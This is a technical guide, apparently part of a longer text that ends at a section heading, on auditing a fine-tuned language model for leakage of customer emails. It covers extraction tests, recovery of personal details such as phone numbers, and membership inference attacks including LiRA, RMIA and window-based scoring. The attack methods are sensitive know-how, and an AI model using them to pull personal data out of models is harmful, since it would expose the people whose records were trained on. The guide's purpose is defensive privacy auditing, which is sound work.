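Once training has finished, the company can test whether the model outputs its customers' emails. Developers usually test this with discoverable extraction, in which they give the model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. This method fits the company's assumed attacker, who has the full text of some messages and can guess standard greetings.

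### The basic test

The common form has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of passages from the training data.
2. Split each passage into a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix, which is the next 50.
3. Give the model the prefix and let it generate 50 tokens, taking the most likely token at every step. Researchers call this greedy decoding.
4. Compare the output with the suffix. The extraction rate is the share of passages for which the two match exactly.

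*How much more extraction risk do we find*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, reports that researchers tend to accept only outputs of at least 50 tokens as evidence of extraction. The procedure suits models that continue a text. Models tuned for chat tend to answer the prompt instead, and extracting text from chat products takes other methods.

The results also depend on which part of each text is tested. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, split the first 100 tokens of each Enron email into a prefix and a suffix. In a customer's email, those tokens might cover only the greeting and the complaint, so the test would miss a phone number in the signature. The company therefore moves the 100-token window through the whole email.

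### One output or many tries

With greedy decoding, a model gives the same output every time, so each passage either counts as extracted or doesn't. In normal use, the software picks at random among the likely tokens, and a user who doesn't get what they want can try again.

Hayes and colleagues show how a greedy test can miss memorized text. They gave Pythia-12B the start of a training passage, and its greedy output matched the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The model ranked the correct 37th token only second most likely, so the output diverged from the training text there and never returned to it. But given the correct 37th token, the model ranked every remaining token of the suffix most likely. With random sampling, it produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

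Probabilistic extraction directly measures the chance, q, that the model produces the suffix in one try. This chance is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given all the text before it.

The auditor can calculate q without generating any text. The auditor gives the model the prefix and the true suffix together, and the model computes the next-token probabilities at every position in a single forward pass (one run of the text through the model). The auditor then multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the true suffix. For example, if the model splits Anna's phone number into four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, q is 0.324, and the model would generate the number about once in three tries.

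Running the model once over an email gives the probability of every passage in it, given all the text before that passage. The company can therefore test all 500,000 emails with less computation than one round of training on them.

q depends on how the software samples. Most of the studies below use top-k sampling with k = 40, which keeps only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Any text that contains a token outside the top 40 at its step therefore has a q of zero. Someone who has downloaded the weights can sample however they like, so the company should also calculate q without this cut-off.

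### How many tries an attacker needs

If one try succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For this to reach a chosen confidence p, (1 − q)ⁿ must be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

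n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, had trained on *The Great Gatsby*. For a passage from the book that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy", it produces the exact suffix with probability q = 0.1431. For 90% confidence of extracting the suffix at least once, n is ln(0.1) / ln(0.8569), or 14.9, so an attacker needs 15 tries. With q = 0.002, the attacker needs about 1,150. When q is small, n for 90% confidence is roughly 2.3 divided by q.

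Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the observed success rates matched the calculated ones. They then applied it to 10,000 Enron emails that were in the training data of the Pythia models. A greedy test extracted 1.3% of the emails from the model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. With unlimited tries, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. These higher rates include emails that would take an unrealistic number of tries to extract, so they are a poor measure of practical risk.

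A greedy test can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. When an email counted only if it would come out with 99.9% confidence, the 2.8-billion-parameter model needed more than 169 tries per email before its probabilistic rate matched its greedy rate. The choice of test can even change which model looks safer, so an extraction rate means little without n and p. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model with the same training data, but a lower probabilistic rate at every number of tries.

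Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values for the number of tries or the confidence level, because a risk that is acceptable for stock phrases may not be acceptable for personal details. The company is publishing its model's weights and can't limit queries, so it allows for 100,000 tries per email and sets the confidence level at 90% (both figures are invented for this example). Any text then counts as extractable if q, the chance of producing it in a single try, is above about 0.000023.

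The attacker still has to recognise the right answer among those outputs. This is easy with a phone number, which he can call, but harder with a sentence from a complaint.

### Exact and near-exact copies

Requiring an exact match rules out a copy with one changed comma. For the *Gatsby* passage, Llama's greedy output matches the book except that it ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. That version has a probability of 0.1477, slightly higher than the exact text. A third version, two edits away, has a probability of 0.0671. The three probabilities add up to 0.358, two and a half times that of the exact text alone.

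The near-verbatim probability is the total probability of all outputs within a set number of edits of the original suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. There are too many such outputs to add up one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token suffix differ from it in at most two places. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 requires about 100,000 outputs per passage.

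Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a cheaper method. Beam search builds several continuations side by side and keeps the most probable ones. In their version:

1. The software extends each partial continuation with its 40 most likely next tokens.
2. It keeps the 20 continuations with the highest probability so far and repeats the first step.
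3. At the 50th token it keeps all the candidates, up to 800 of them.
4. It discards those more than five edits from the true suffix and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

"Decoding-constrained" means the probabilities are those of the sampling rule the audit assumes, here top-k with k = 40. Each probability is exact, but the search may miss some near copies, so the sum is a lower bound. Computing it takes about as much compute as generating 20 outputs.

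Such a narrow search works because memorized text stays close to the model's first choices. Any token that isn't the first choice has a probability of at most 0.5, so a 50-token text with a total probability of 0.001 can depart from the first choice at most nine times. For the *Gatsby* passage, the search gave a lower bound of 0.716 on the probability of a near copy, five times the probability of an exact copy. At that rate, an attacker needs two tries to be 90% confident of getting a near copy, compared with 15 for an exact copy.

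Cooper and colleagues also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. For the probabilistic tests, they counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The broadest test found four times as much extraction as the usual one. Rates stayed near zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training. The difference between exact and near-exact tests can be much larger for a single passage. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages counted as extracted only if near copies were included, and 1,289 of these could not be generated exactly under top-k sampling. In one case, versions with slight differences, such as a space after a dash, had a combined probability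 of 0.777.

A tolerance of five edits can hide errors in personal data. If Anna's phone number takes up four tokens, the model could get every digit wrong and the passage would still count as extracted. Near-exact matching is a good measure of how much of an email's wording the model has memorized, but the company needs a separate test for the phone number.

### Text the model never saw

A correct completion doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on web text and collected passages for which the models, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models, which still completed up to 40% of the passages. When they instead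 deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the retrained models completed about 1%.

They searched the training data for the sources of a random sample of these remaining passages and found near-duplicates every time. With the strictest filter, more of the remaining text was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a model with a billion parameters and found that many of the passages the model completed were software licences and other boilerplate.

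An auditor should treat these two causes differently, because completing a Roman numeral sequence reveals nothing about anyone, while a completion that comes from a near-duplicate, such as a reply that quotes Anna's email, is still a leak. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on many copies of a text, with about half the tokens in each copy replaced by random ones, and even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly. Redaction may therefore fail if it removes different details from different copies of an email.

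To account for predictable text, testers can run the same test on comparable text that the model has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 32B in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cut-off and 5,000 from the following year. With suffixes of only ten tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the false positive rate, based on the unseen passages, was 1.84%. Predictability alone would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages and one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

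The auditor can also use the unseen passages to set the threshold for q. The auditor calculates q for each of them, chooses an acceptable false positive rate, and sets the threshold so that only that share of unseen passages exceeds it. Training passages above the threshold count as memorized. With N unseen passages, the lowest false positive rate the auditor can certify is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.1% for 1,000 passages.

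This also answers the objection that extraction can't be evidence of memorization if models complete text they never saw. Cooper and colleagues reply that many of Liu's "unseen" passages had near-duplicates in the training data, and that a matched comparison accounts for predictable text. The reply is convincing as long as the comparison text matches the training text. Hayes and colleagues used spam as the unseen text for their Enron test. After 500,000 tries, at 90% confidence, they extracted 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the spam. That rules out blind luck as the main explanation, but spam is a poor match for Enron mail, as it was in the zero-run audit.

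The company's best comparison is a random sample of customers whose emails it kept out of training. It can also run the test on the open model it started from, which was not trained on any of the emails. If that model also completes a passage, the passage is public or predictable. However, this check will not catch the company's own templates, such as a returns notice that appears in thousands of emails, because the open model was not trained on them.

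To remove such boilerplate, the company should count the customers whose emails contain a passage, not the total number of copies. It can remove a returns notice that appears in 5,000 customers' emails. It must keep a signature that appears 20 times in one customer's emails, because the audit is meant to find that kind of text.

### What an average hides

Most extraction rates are averages over random passages, and an average can be low even when a model has memorized a few works almost completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6% on random passages from the collection.

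They then tested each book from beginning to end, starting a new 100-token window every ten characters, and measured coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one extractable suffix. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. For the first Harry Potter book, suffixes with q of at least 1% covered 91% of the text, and those with q of at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, coverage at the 1% threshold was 0.38%. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%.

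These figures come from feeding the model pieces of the real book. For Harry Potter, the team also started Llama 3.1 70B with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, with no further help except chapter headings that the software inserted. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

The controls support the method. In one of the books, Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, completed only widely quoted passages, such as lines from the King James Bible. The Llama models completed only copyright notices and popular quotations in books published after their training.

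Low coverage with a short prefix is weaker evidence that a book is safe from extraction than low coverage with a long one. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. An attacker who has a long email thread may therefore extract more text than an attacker who has a single line.

A model can also memorize text that nobody could realistically extract. In the 2026 study with matched comparisons, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B had not trained on. After the team removed quotations from older sources, passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored higher than anything in the newer book. But only 12.3% would come out verbatim within 100,000 tries, at 95% confidence. The least likely of the memorized passages would take around 3 × 10²¹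 tries.

For the company, a customer is the equivalent of a book. Suppose the model has memorized all 20 emails from one customer. A random sample of 1,000 emails out of 500,000 has only about a 4% chance of including any of them, so the audit would most likely miss that customer. Since one forward pass per email takes little compute, the company should test every email and report how many customers have at least one extractable passage, along with the results for the worst-affected customers. An average extraction rate of 0.1% could mean one email each from 500 customers or all 20 emails from each of 25 customers.

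### Searching for personal details

A model may be able to reproduce a person's phone number but not the 50 tokens around it. To find such cases, the auditor locates every phone number, email address and similar detail in the training data, prompts the model with the text leading up to each one, and scores only the detail.

In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested extraction on 500 documents from the Pythia models' training data, 300 containing an email address and 200 a phone number. He generated 32 outputs from each document's prefix and checked whether any contained the exact detail. He then repeated the test with a prefix from an unrelated context, and counted a leak only if the detail appeared after the original prefix alone. This excludes details that the model produces regardless of context. By this standard, the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, leaked the details in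 83 documents, or 16.6%. The rate was 21.3% for email addresses. It was 12.1% when the prefix was ordinary prose and about three times as high when the prefix was code or markup.

The true figure could be higher or lower. With only 32 tries, a detail with q = 0.002 has a 6% chance of appearing, so the test misses most of the less likely leaks. On the other hand, the unrelated prefix removes any clues in the original one. If an email mentions Anna Lind and her employer, a model could guess an address like anna.lind@ plus the company's name without having memorized it. The wording of a prompt can also act as a clue. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) found that models leaked slightly more email addresses, mostly Gmail addresses, when prompted in English, and suggests that the word "mail" in the prompt may have nudged them towards "gmail".

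Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use a reference model to control for clues. They split the data in half, train one model on each half, and compare the probabilities the two models give to the same detail. Both models can use the clues, so any large difference comes from one model having trained on that record. If the detail also appears earlier in the document, they start the prefix after that point so the model can't copy it. The company could do the same, but it would need extra fine-tuning runs.

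They also found that stopping training when the loss on held-out text is lowest prevents much of the memorization, but helps least with rare details that are hard to predict. Phone numbers are such details, so developers still need to test whether they can be extracted, even when the loss curve looks healthy.

The planted emails avoid clues because their order numbers are random. The probabilities of all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers add up to at most 1, so at most a million of them can have a probability of one in a million or higher. A held-back order number therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that probability by luck. If many of the planted numbers reach it, the model has memorized them, even though extracting one at that probability would take about 2.3 million tries.

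Short, common values, by contrast, need a stricter test than an exact match. *CTIGuardian* (2025) tested models fine-tuned on reports about cyberattacks and counted exact matches. One model leaked 19.2% of port numbers, which identify services on a computer, but only 13.6% of email addresses. Many of the records mention the same few ports, such as port 80, so a match may reveal nothing about any particular record. Postcodes and first names in the company's emails raise the same problem, so the company should count them only when they appear alongside something that identifies the customer.

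Near misses matter more for numbers than for prose. If an attacker has a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit, without knowing which, there are only 90 alternatives to try. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested models that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, giving them Enron emails with only the personal details blanked out. Fine-tuning one of these models on the emails raised exact recovery of phone numbers from 0.3% to 28.9%. Accepting near misses added another 12.4 percentage points. Most language models see only the text before a gap, so the company's model may leak less, but the increase is large enough to justify testing after fine-tuning instead of relying on results for the original model.

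All these tests give the attacker a prefix from the real email. The company should also test what the model outputs without one. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-J-6B, an open model, 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were empty. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. They counted only addresses found in those emails, because a model asked for an address will almost always write something that looks like one. The company can do the same by generating a large batch of emails and checking every phone number and address in them against its customer records.

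## Testing whether a record's presence can be detected

An email that nobody could extract may still leave a trace in the model, and membership inference tests for that trace.

Every attack computes a score for each record and flags the records whose score passes a threshold. The attacks differ mainly in how they account for text that is easy for any model to predict.

### From a loss threshold to a reference model

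The simplest attack flags a record as training data if its loss, usually averaged over its tokens, is low. Low loss does not reliably distinguish memorized text from ordinary text. "Thank you for your help" has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and a complaint full of product codes can have a high loss even if the model trained on it.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared this attack with four that try to correct for difficulty. Three of them need only the target model:

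- The zlib attack divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program, because predictable text compresses well.
- The neighbourhood attack subtracts the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text.
- Min-K% averages the loss over only the k% of tokens that the model found least likely. Text that the model has not trained on is more likely to contain a few very surprising tokens.

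Suppose a message has ten tokens and k is 20. Min-K% averages the losses of the two tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, the losses are 4.6 and 3.0, and the message's score is 3.8. A lower score suggests that the message was in the training data.

The remaining attack uses a reference model trained on different data. A record's reference score is its loss under the reference model minus its loss under the target model, the same comparison Mitchell and colleagues made for their canaries. The ideal reference would be the target model retrained without the record.

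### LiRA and its cost

One reference model gives no idea of how much the loss on an email varies from one training run to the next. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, measures this variation by training many models:

1. Train each reference model on a random half of a pool of records, so that every record is in the training data of about half the models.
2. For a record x, compute the loss under every reference model. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on x and another to the losses from models that did not.
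3. Compute the target model's loss on x and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

The score is the ratio of the two heights:

Λ(x) = p_in(f(x)) / p_out(f(x))

Here f(x) is the target's loss on x, and p_in and p_out are the curves for models trained with and without x. In an invented example, the "in" curve is centred on 2.0 and the "out" curve on 2.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 2.05, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the email as if it did not, so the ratio is about 2.7.

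Training the reference models takes most of the attack's compute. The attacker has to know the target's architecture and training settings, have similar data, and repeat the training run for each reference model. If pretraining the target took a month, training 128 reference models on the same hardware would take more than ten years. For a three-hour fine-tuning run, it would take 16 days. The same reference models can be used to test every record in the pool, so testing more records adds little compute.

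The robust membership inference attack, or RMIA, is designed to work with fewer reference models. It divides the target model's score on a record by the reference models' average score, does the same for thousands of other records, and counts how many of them have a lower ratio than the record being tested.

### Tests that measured the wrong thing

Duan and colleagues tested the simpler attacks on Pythia models, and most did barely better than guessing. On the 12-billion-parameter model, across the whole training collection, the AUC was 0.513 for the loss attack, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference attack. Other researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7 for attacks on pretrained models.

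Duan and colleagues attributed much of this difference to the choice of non-members, because the other researchers had taken members from before the model's training cut-off and non-members from after it. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example, the WikiMIA benchmark, which used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. Debeshee Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in these articles and never queried the language model. The classifier correctly identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best published attack on that benchmark. The zero-run audit of Cebere and colleagues tries to correct for this mismatch between members and non-members.

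Data cleaning can cause the same fault. When Duan and colleagues kept only the GitHub non-members that shared little text with the training data, the AUC of the zlib attack rose from 0.690 to 0.908, although the model had not changed. Removing duplicates can also bias a test if the developer compares the held-out texts only with the training data. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rare document with two copies. Cleaning removes one copy if both are in the training data, but keeps both if they are in the held-out set. The company should therefore remove duplicates from all its emails together before choosing which to hold back.

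### Building a fair test

The most reliable fix is to choose the non-members at random before training, as the company does with its canaries and a sample of its customers. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this with real documents and a real training recipe in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Before training, they made 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert.

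The model's developer had already published the model that the same run produced without the inserted documents. This gave Banaei and colleagues an almost ideal reference model, which no real attacker would have. They compared it with weaker references on 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the inserted document just once.

| Attack | Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
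|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not given |
| Min-K% | None | 0.527 | 1.3% | Not given |
| Reference score | The model before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Reference score | Same recipe and data, different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Reference score | Same run without the documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the model had trained on a collection. Training raised the probability of the inserted document more than that of its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but an auditor who used only the loss or Min-K% might have concluded that training on a document once left no trace. The effect varied so much between documents that even with the best reference, an auditor could rarely identify an inserted document with confidence.

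Even with a reference model, the test needs non-members that match the records being tested. Training on some scientific papers makes others easier to predict. In this experiment, the loss on papers from arXiv, a research archive, fell by 0.042 per token for papers the model had never trained on. Training on a paper itself lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. For the same reason, the company has to compare customers' emails with other customers' emails, not with general web text.

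Developers who held out no data can compare texts used before and after a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. If they shuffled the data, the two groups are random samples of the same collection. Wang and colleagues took a Pythia checkpoint from near the end of the first pass through the data, with earlier texts as members and later ones as non-members. Classifiers that used only the text could not tell the groups apart, with AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. Six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters also performed close to chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.

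This method tests the checkpoint rather than the finished model, and it works only during the first pass. As with a held-out sample, the company would have to keep each customer's emails together, training on all of them before the checkpoint or all of them after it.

With either method, the auditor should train a classifier on the text alone and check that its AUC is close to 0.5. The canary pairs should pass because the company generated them all in the same way, but the check could catch a mistake such as a filter that removed the longest planted emails. The AUCs that Wang and colleagues reported had standard errors of about 0.013. The company's 1,000 planted and 1,000 held-back canaries would give about the same precision, so an AUC of 0.52 could be luck.

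### What the strongest attack found in pretrained models

Near-random results could mean either that the attacks were weak or that the models leaked little about individual records. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested which explanation was right by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. The team trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a large collection of web text. Each attack used 128 reference models. Each training set was a random half of a larger pool, so members and non-members came from the same source.

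The main experiment imitated ordinary pretraining. Each model trained for one epoch (a single pass through its data) on about 20 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation according to one widely used rule.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
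| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results across sizes, because the training data grew in proportion to the model, and they could not fully explain the drop at 489 million parameters. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack. A developer therefore can't run LiRA on a small version of its model and assume that the result applies to the full-size one.

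Repeated training had a much larger effect. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data. When the team halved the data and trained for two passes, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on 7 million texts, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. With about 524,000 texts, it rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after thirteen. The company has about that many emails, but it is fine-tuning a much larger model, while this one was trained from scratch. At very low false positive rates, however, the attack sometimes identified fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

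Removing duplicates from C4 barely changed the AUC, from 0.683 to 0.680, but the procedure removed only about 4% of the dataset. Documents are easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues detected 6% of arXiv papers at a 1% false positive rate when the model trained on them once, 41% after four copies and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because each number of repeated copies was tested on only about 100 pairs.

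LiRA's weak results also may not hold for the largest models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that controls for differences such as date and vocabulary, includes a set of school mathematics problems from a late stage of training. On these problems, attacks that need no reference model approached an AUC of 1.0 against the 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Banaei and colleagues note that the benchmark does not match texts on difficulty, which could explain some of this success.

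### Unstable verdicts on individual records

An AUC measures an attack's performance over many records and can obscure how unreliable the attack is on any one of them. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models on different random halves of 16.8 million texts, so each text was in the training data of about 64 models. They attacked each model in turn, using the others as references, and measured how the attack's estimated probability of membership for a text varied across the models trained on it.

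The average probability that LiRA gave to a true member was 0.543, barely above chance. For a typical text, this probability varied across models with a standard deviation of 0.143. If the attack flags anything above 0.5, the same email could count as exposed in one training run and safe in the next, even though both models were trained on it. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), a later version of the study, concludes that many decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

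Randomness in an attack can also change which members it catches. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), a study of membership attacks in general, repeated each attack with different random seeds on the same 30,000 records. At a 1% false positive rate, the strongest attacks together caught about five times as many members over several runs as in a single run. For most attacks, the members caught in every run numbered fewer than 50. The simple loss attack involves no randomness, so it always flagged the same records.

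An auditor can use these attacks to estimate how much a training procedure leaks overall, but a list of "exposed customers" from one run would be misleading.

Hayes and colleagues found that the texts easiest to detect tended to be longer and to contain more unusual words. Texts from late in training were also easier to detect on average, which they attribute to the model forgetting earlier ones. Banaei and colleagues, however, found that timing made little difference in the finished OLMo model. Early documents had lost most of their initial trace, but that trace had been larger because the learning rate was higher early in the run.

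### Records that can be detected but not extracted

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the records that LiRA detected were the ones an attacker could extract. They took the 1,000 records with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from a random choice. They then ran a probabilistic extraction test on each record, with a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens.

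They calculate that even the easiest member would take about 230,000 tries to extract with 90% confidence, based on a negative log-probability of about 5 on their graph. This figure is right if the logarithm is base 10, which makes q, the chance of success in one try, 0.00001. If the logarithm is natural, q is about 0.0067 and an attacker would need only about 340 tries.

If 230,000 is correct, the company's extraction test, which allows 100,000 tries per email, would have detected no leakage from any of these records. The company therefore needs both tests. This comparison covers only one small model after a single pass through its data, so it does not show that the two risks are unrelated in every model.

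### Why fine-tuned models are easier to attack

The company is more exposed to these attacks than a developer who pretrains a model, because fine-tuning often makes several passes through its data and the attacker can download the original open model to use as a reference. Recent attacks improve on the plain reference score by using scores for individual tokens instead of one average.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's first choice of token is wrong. In training, the push towards the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so a token with p = 0.05 gets a much stronger push than one with p = 0.99. At each wrong position, the attack compares the correct token's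 log-probability under the fine-tuned and original models. The score, EZ, is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the increases total 6 and the decreases total 2, the score is 3. The attack takes one forward pass through each model.

They fine-tuned three models for three passes over 10,000 passages from XSum, a collection of news articles, and kept the version of each with the lowest loss on other text. The table shows the share of members that the attack detected at a 1% false positive rate.

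| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Training all the weights left almost every passage detectable in the two larger models. LoRA gave much better protection, though less as the models grew. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA rank, 16, and a higher rank might leak more.

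Two of their other results suggest that the company's emails would be harder to detect. With LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack's AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training passages to 0.724 with 250,000, and the company has twice that many emails. On a dataset of Enron emails and spam, the attack had an AUC of 0.886 against an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA, but detected only 3.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate. In a separate test, the false alarms were mostly short texts, averaging 94 tokens compared with 363 for all non-members. The company should check its own results by length, because many support emails are only a few lines long.

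*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of averages. Fine-tuning can greatly reduce the loss on a few words that are common throughout the dataset, such as a product name. These words can dominate the average even though they appear in members and non-members alike. The attack slides a short window along the text and records a vote for membership whenever the fine-tuned model has a lower loss there than the original model. It repeats this with several window sizes and combines the shares of votes.

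In an invented example, the company fine-tuned its model on one of two 50-token emails, which lowered the loss on each of that email's tokens by 0.2. On the other email, the loss rose by 0.05 on 49 tokens but fell by 15 on a product name in the middle. The average reduction is 0.20 for the member and 0.25 for the non-member, so the plain reference score puts them in the wrong order. With windows of five tokens, the member gets all 46 votes and the non-member gets 5, from the windows that contain the product name.

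Across eleven datasets, the window attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%. A 2024 audit that used the best attack then available could therefore have missed much of what an attacker can detect now.

Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues apply a similar idea to pretrained models in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. Their attack tracks how well the model predicts successive parts of a text. Context matters because a model can easily predict a repeated phrase by copying it from earlier in the text, even if it hasn't memorized the phrase.

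### Which attack to run at each budget

The right attack depends mainly on how many extra training runs the developer can afford.

| Extra training runs | Attack | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with no earlier version of the model | Loss, Min-K% and context-aware attacks | A low result is weak evidence of safety |
| None, with the original model available | Reference score, EZ and window attacks | The original model has not adapted to this kind of text |
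| One | The same attacks with a closer reference model | One model can't show how much the loss varies between runs |
| 4 to 16 | RMIA | It needs thousands of comparison records to work at low false positive rates |
| 64 to 128 | LiRA | The cost is usually too high for pretraining |

Any developer who fine-tunes an open model has the original, so there is little reason to use only the loss or Min-K%. Running EZ and the window attack on all the company's canaries and held-out customers takes two forward passes per email. If the company tries several attacks and reports the best, it should choose that attack using half of the test records and measure its performance on the other half. Otherwise it may report an attack that scored best by chance.

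Training one extra model as a reference could improve the test considerably. In the OLMo experiment, replacing the earlier version of the model with a reference trained on the same kind of data raised the AUC from 0.603 to 0.745. The company can fine-tune its reference on the same customer emails but without any canaries. If the reference were trained on the held-back canaries, it would predict these non-members unusually well, and the attack could separate members from non-members even if the target had leaked nothing. To test real customers, the company has to train the reference without the emails of any customer in the test, whether member or non-member.

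With more runs, the choice between RMIA and LiRA depends on how many there are. Hayes and colleagues compared the two on a 140-million-parameter model. With four reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. They were about equal with 16, and with 64, LiRA had an AUC of 0.678 and RMIA 0.658. Going from 128 to 256 models improved LiRA's AUC by only 0.2%. To test its canaries with LiRA, the company would keep the customer emails the same in every run but flip new coins for the canary pairs each time, so that each canary is in about half the runs.

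The company should also combine the scores from all of a customer's emails, since its privacy unit is the customer. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of ten documents, the AUC rose from 0.603 to 0.771 with the earlier version of the model as the reference, and from 0.767 to 0.949 with the ideal reference. They drew those documents independently, whereas one customer's emails resemble each other, so the company's gain could differ.

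If the company won't be able to recall a model's weights after release, it should first run the attacks that need little compute. If these reveal clear leakage, the company can fix the problem before testing further. If they reveal little leakage, it should spend the 16 days on LiRA before treating that result as reassuring.

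## Reporting how strong an attack was

Once an attack has scored all 2,000 canaries, the company has to summarize the scores in a few numbers that other people can compare. The same scores can look harmless or alarming depending on which numbers the company picks.

### Why AUC can hide the people most at risk

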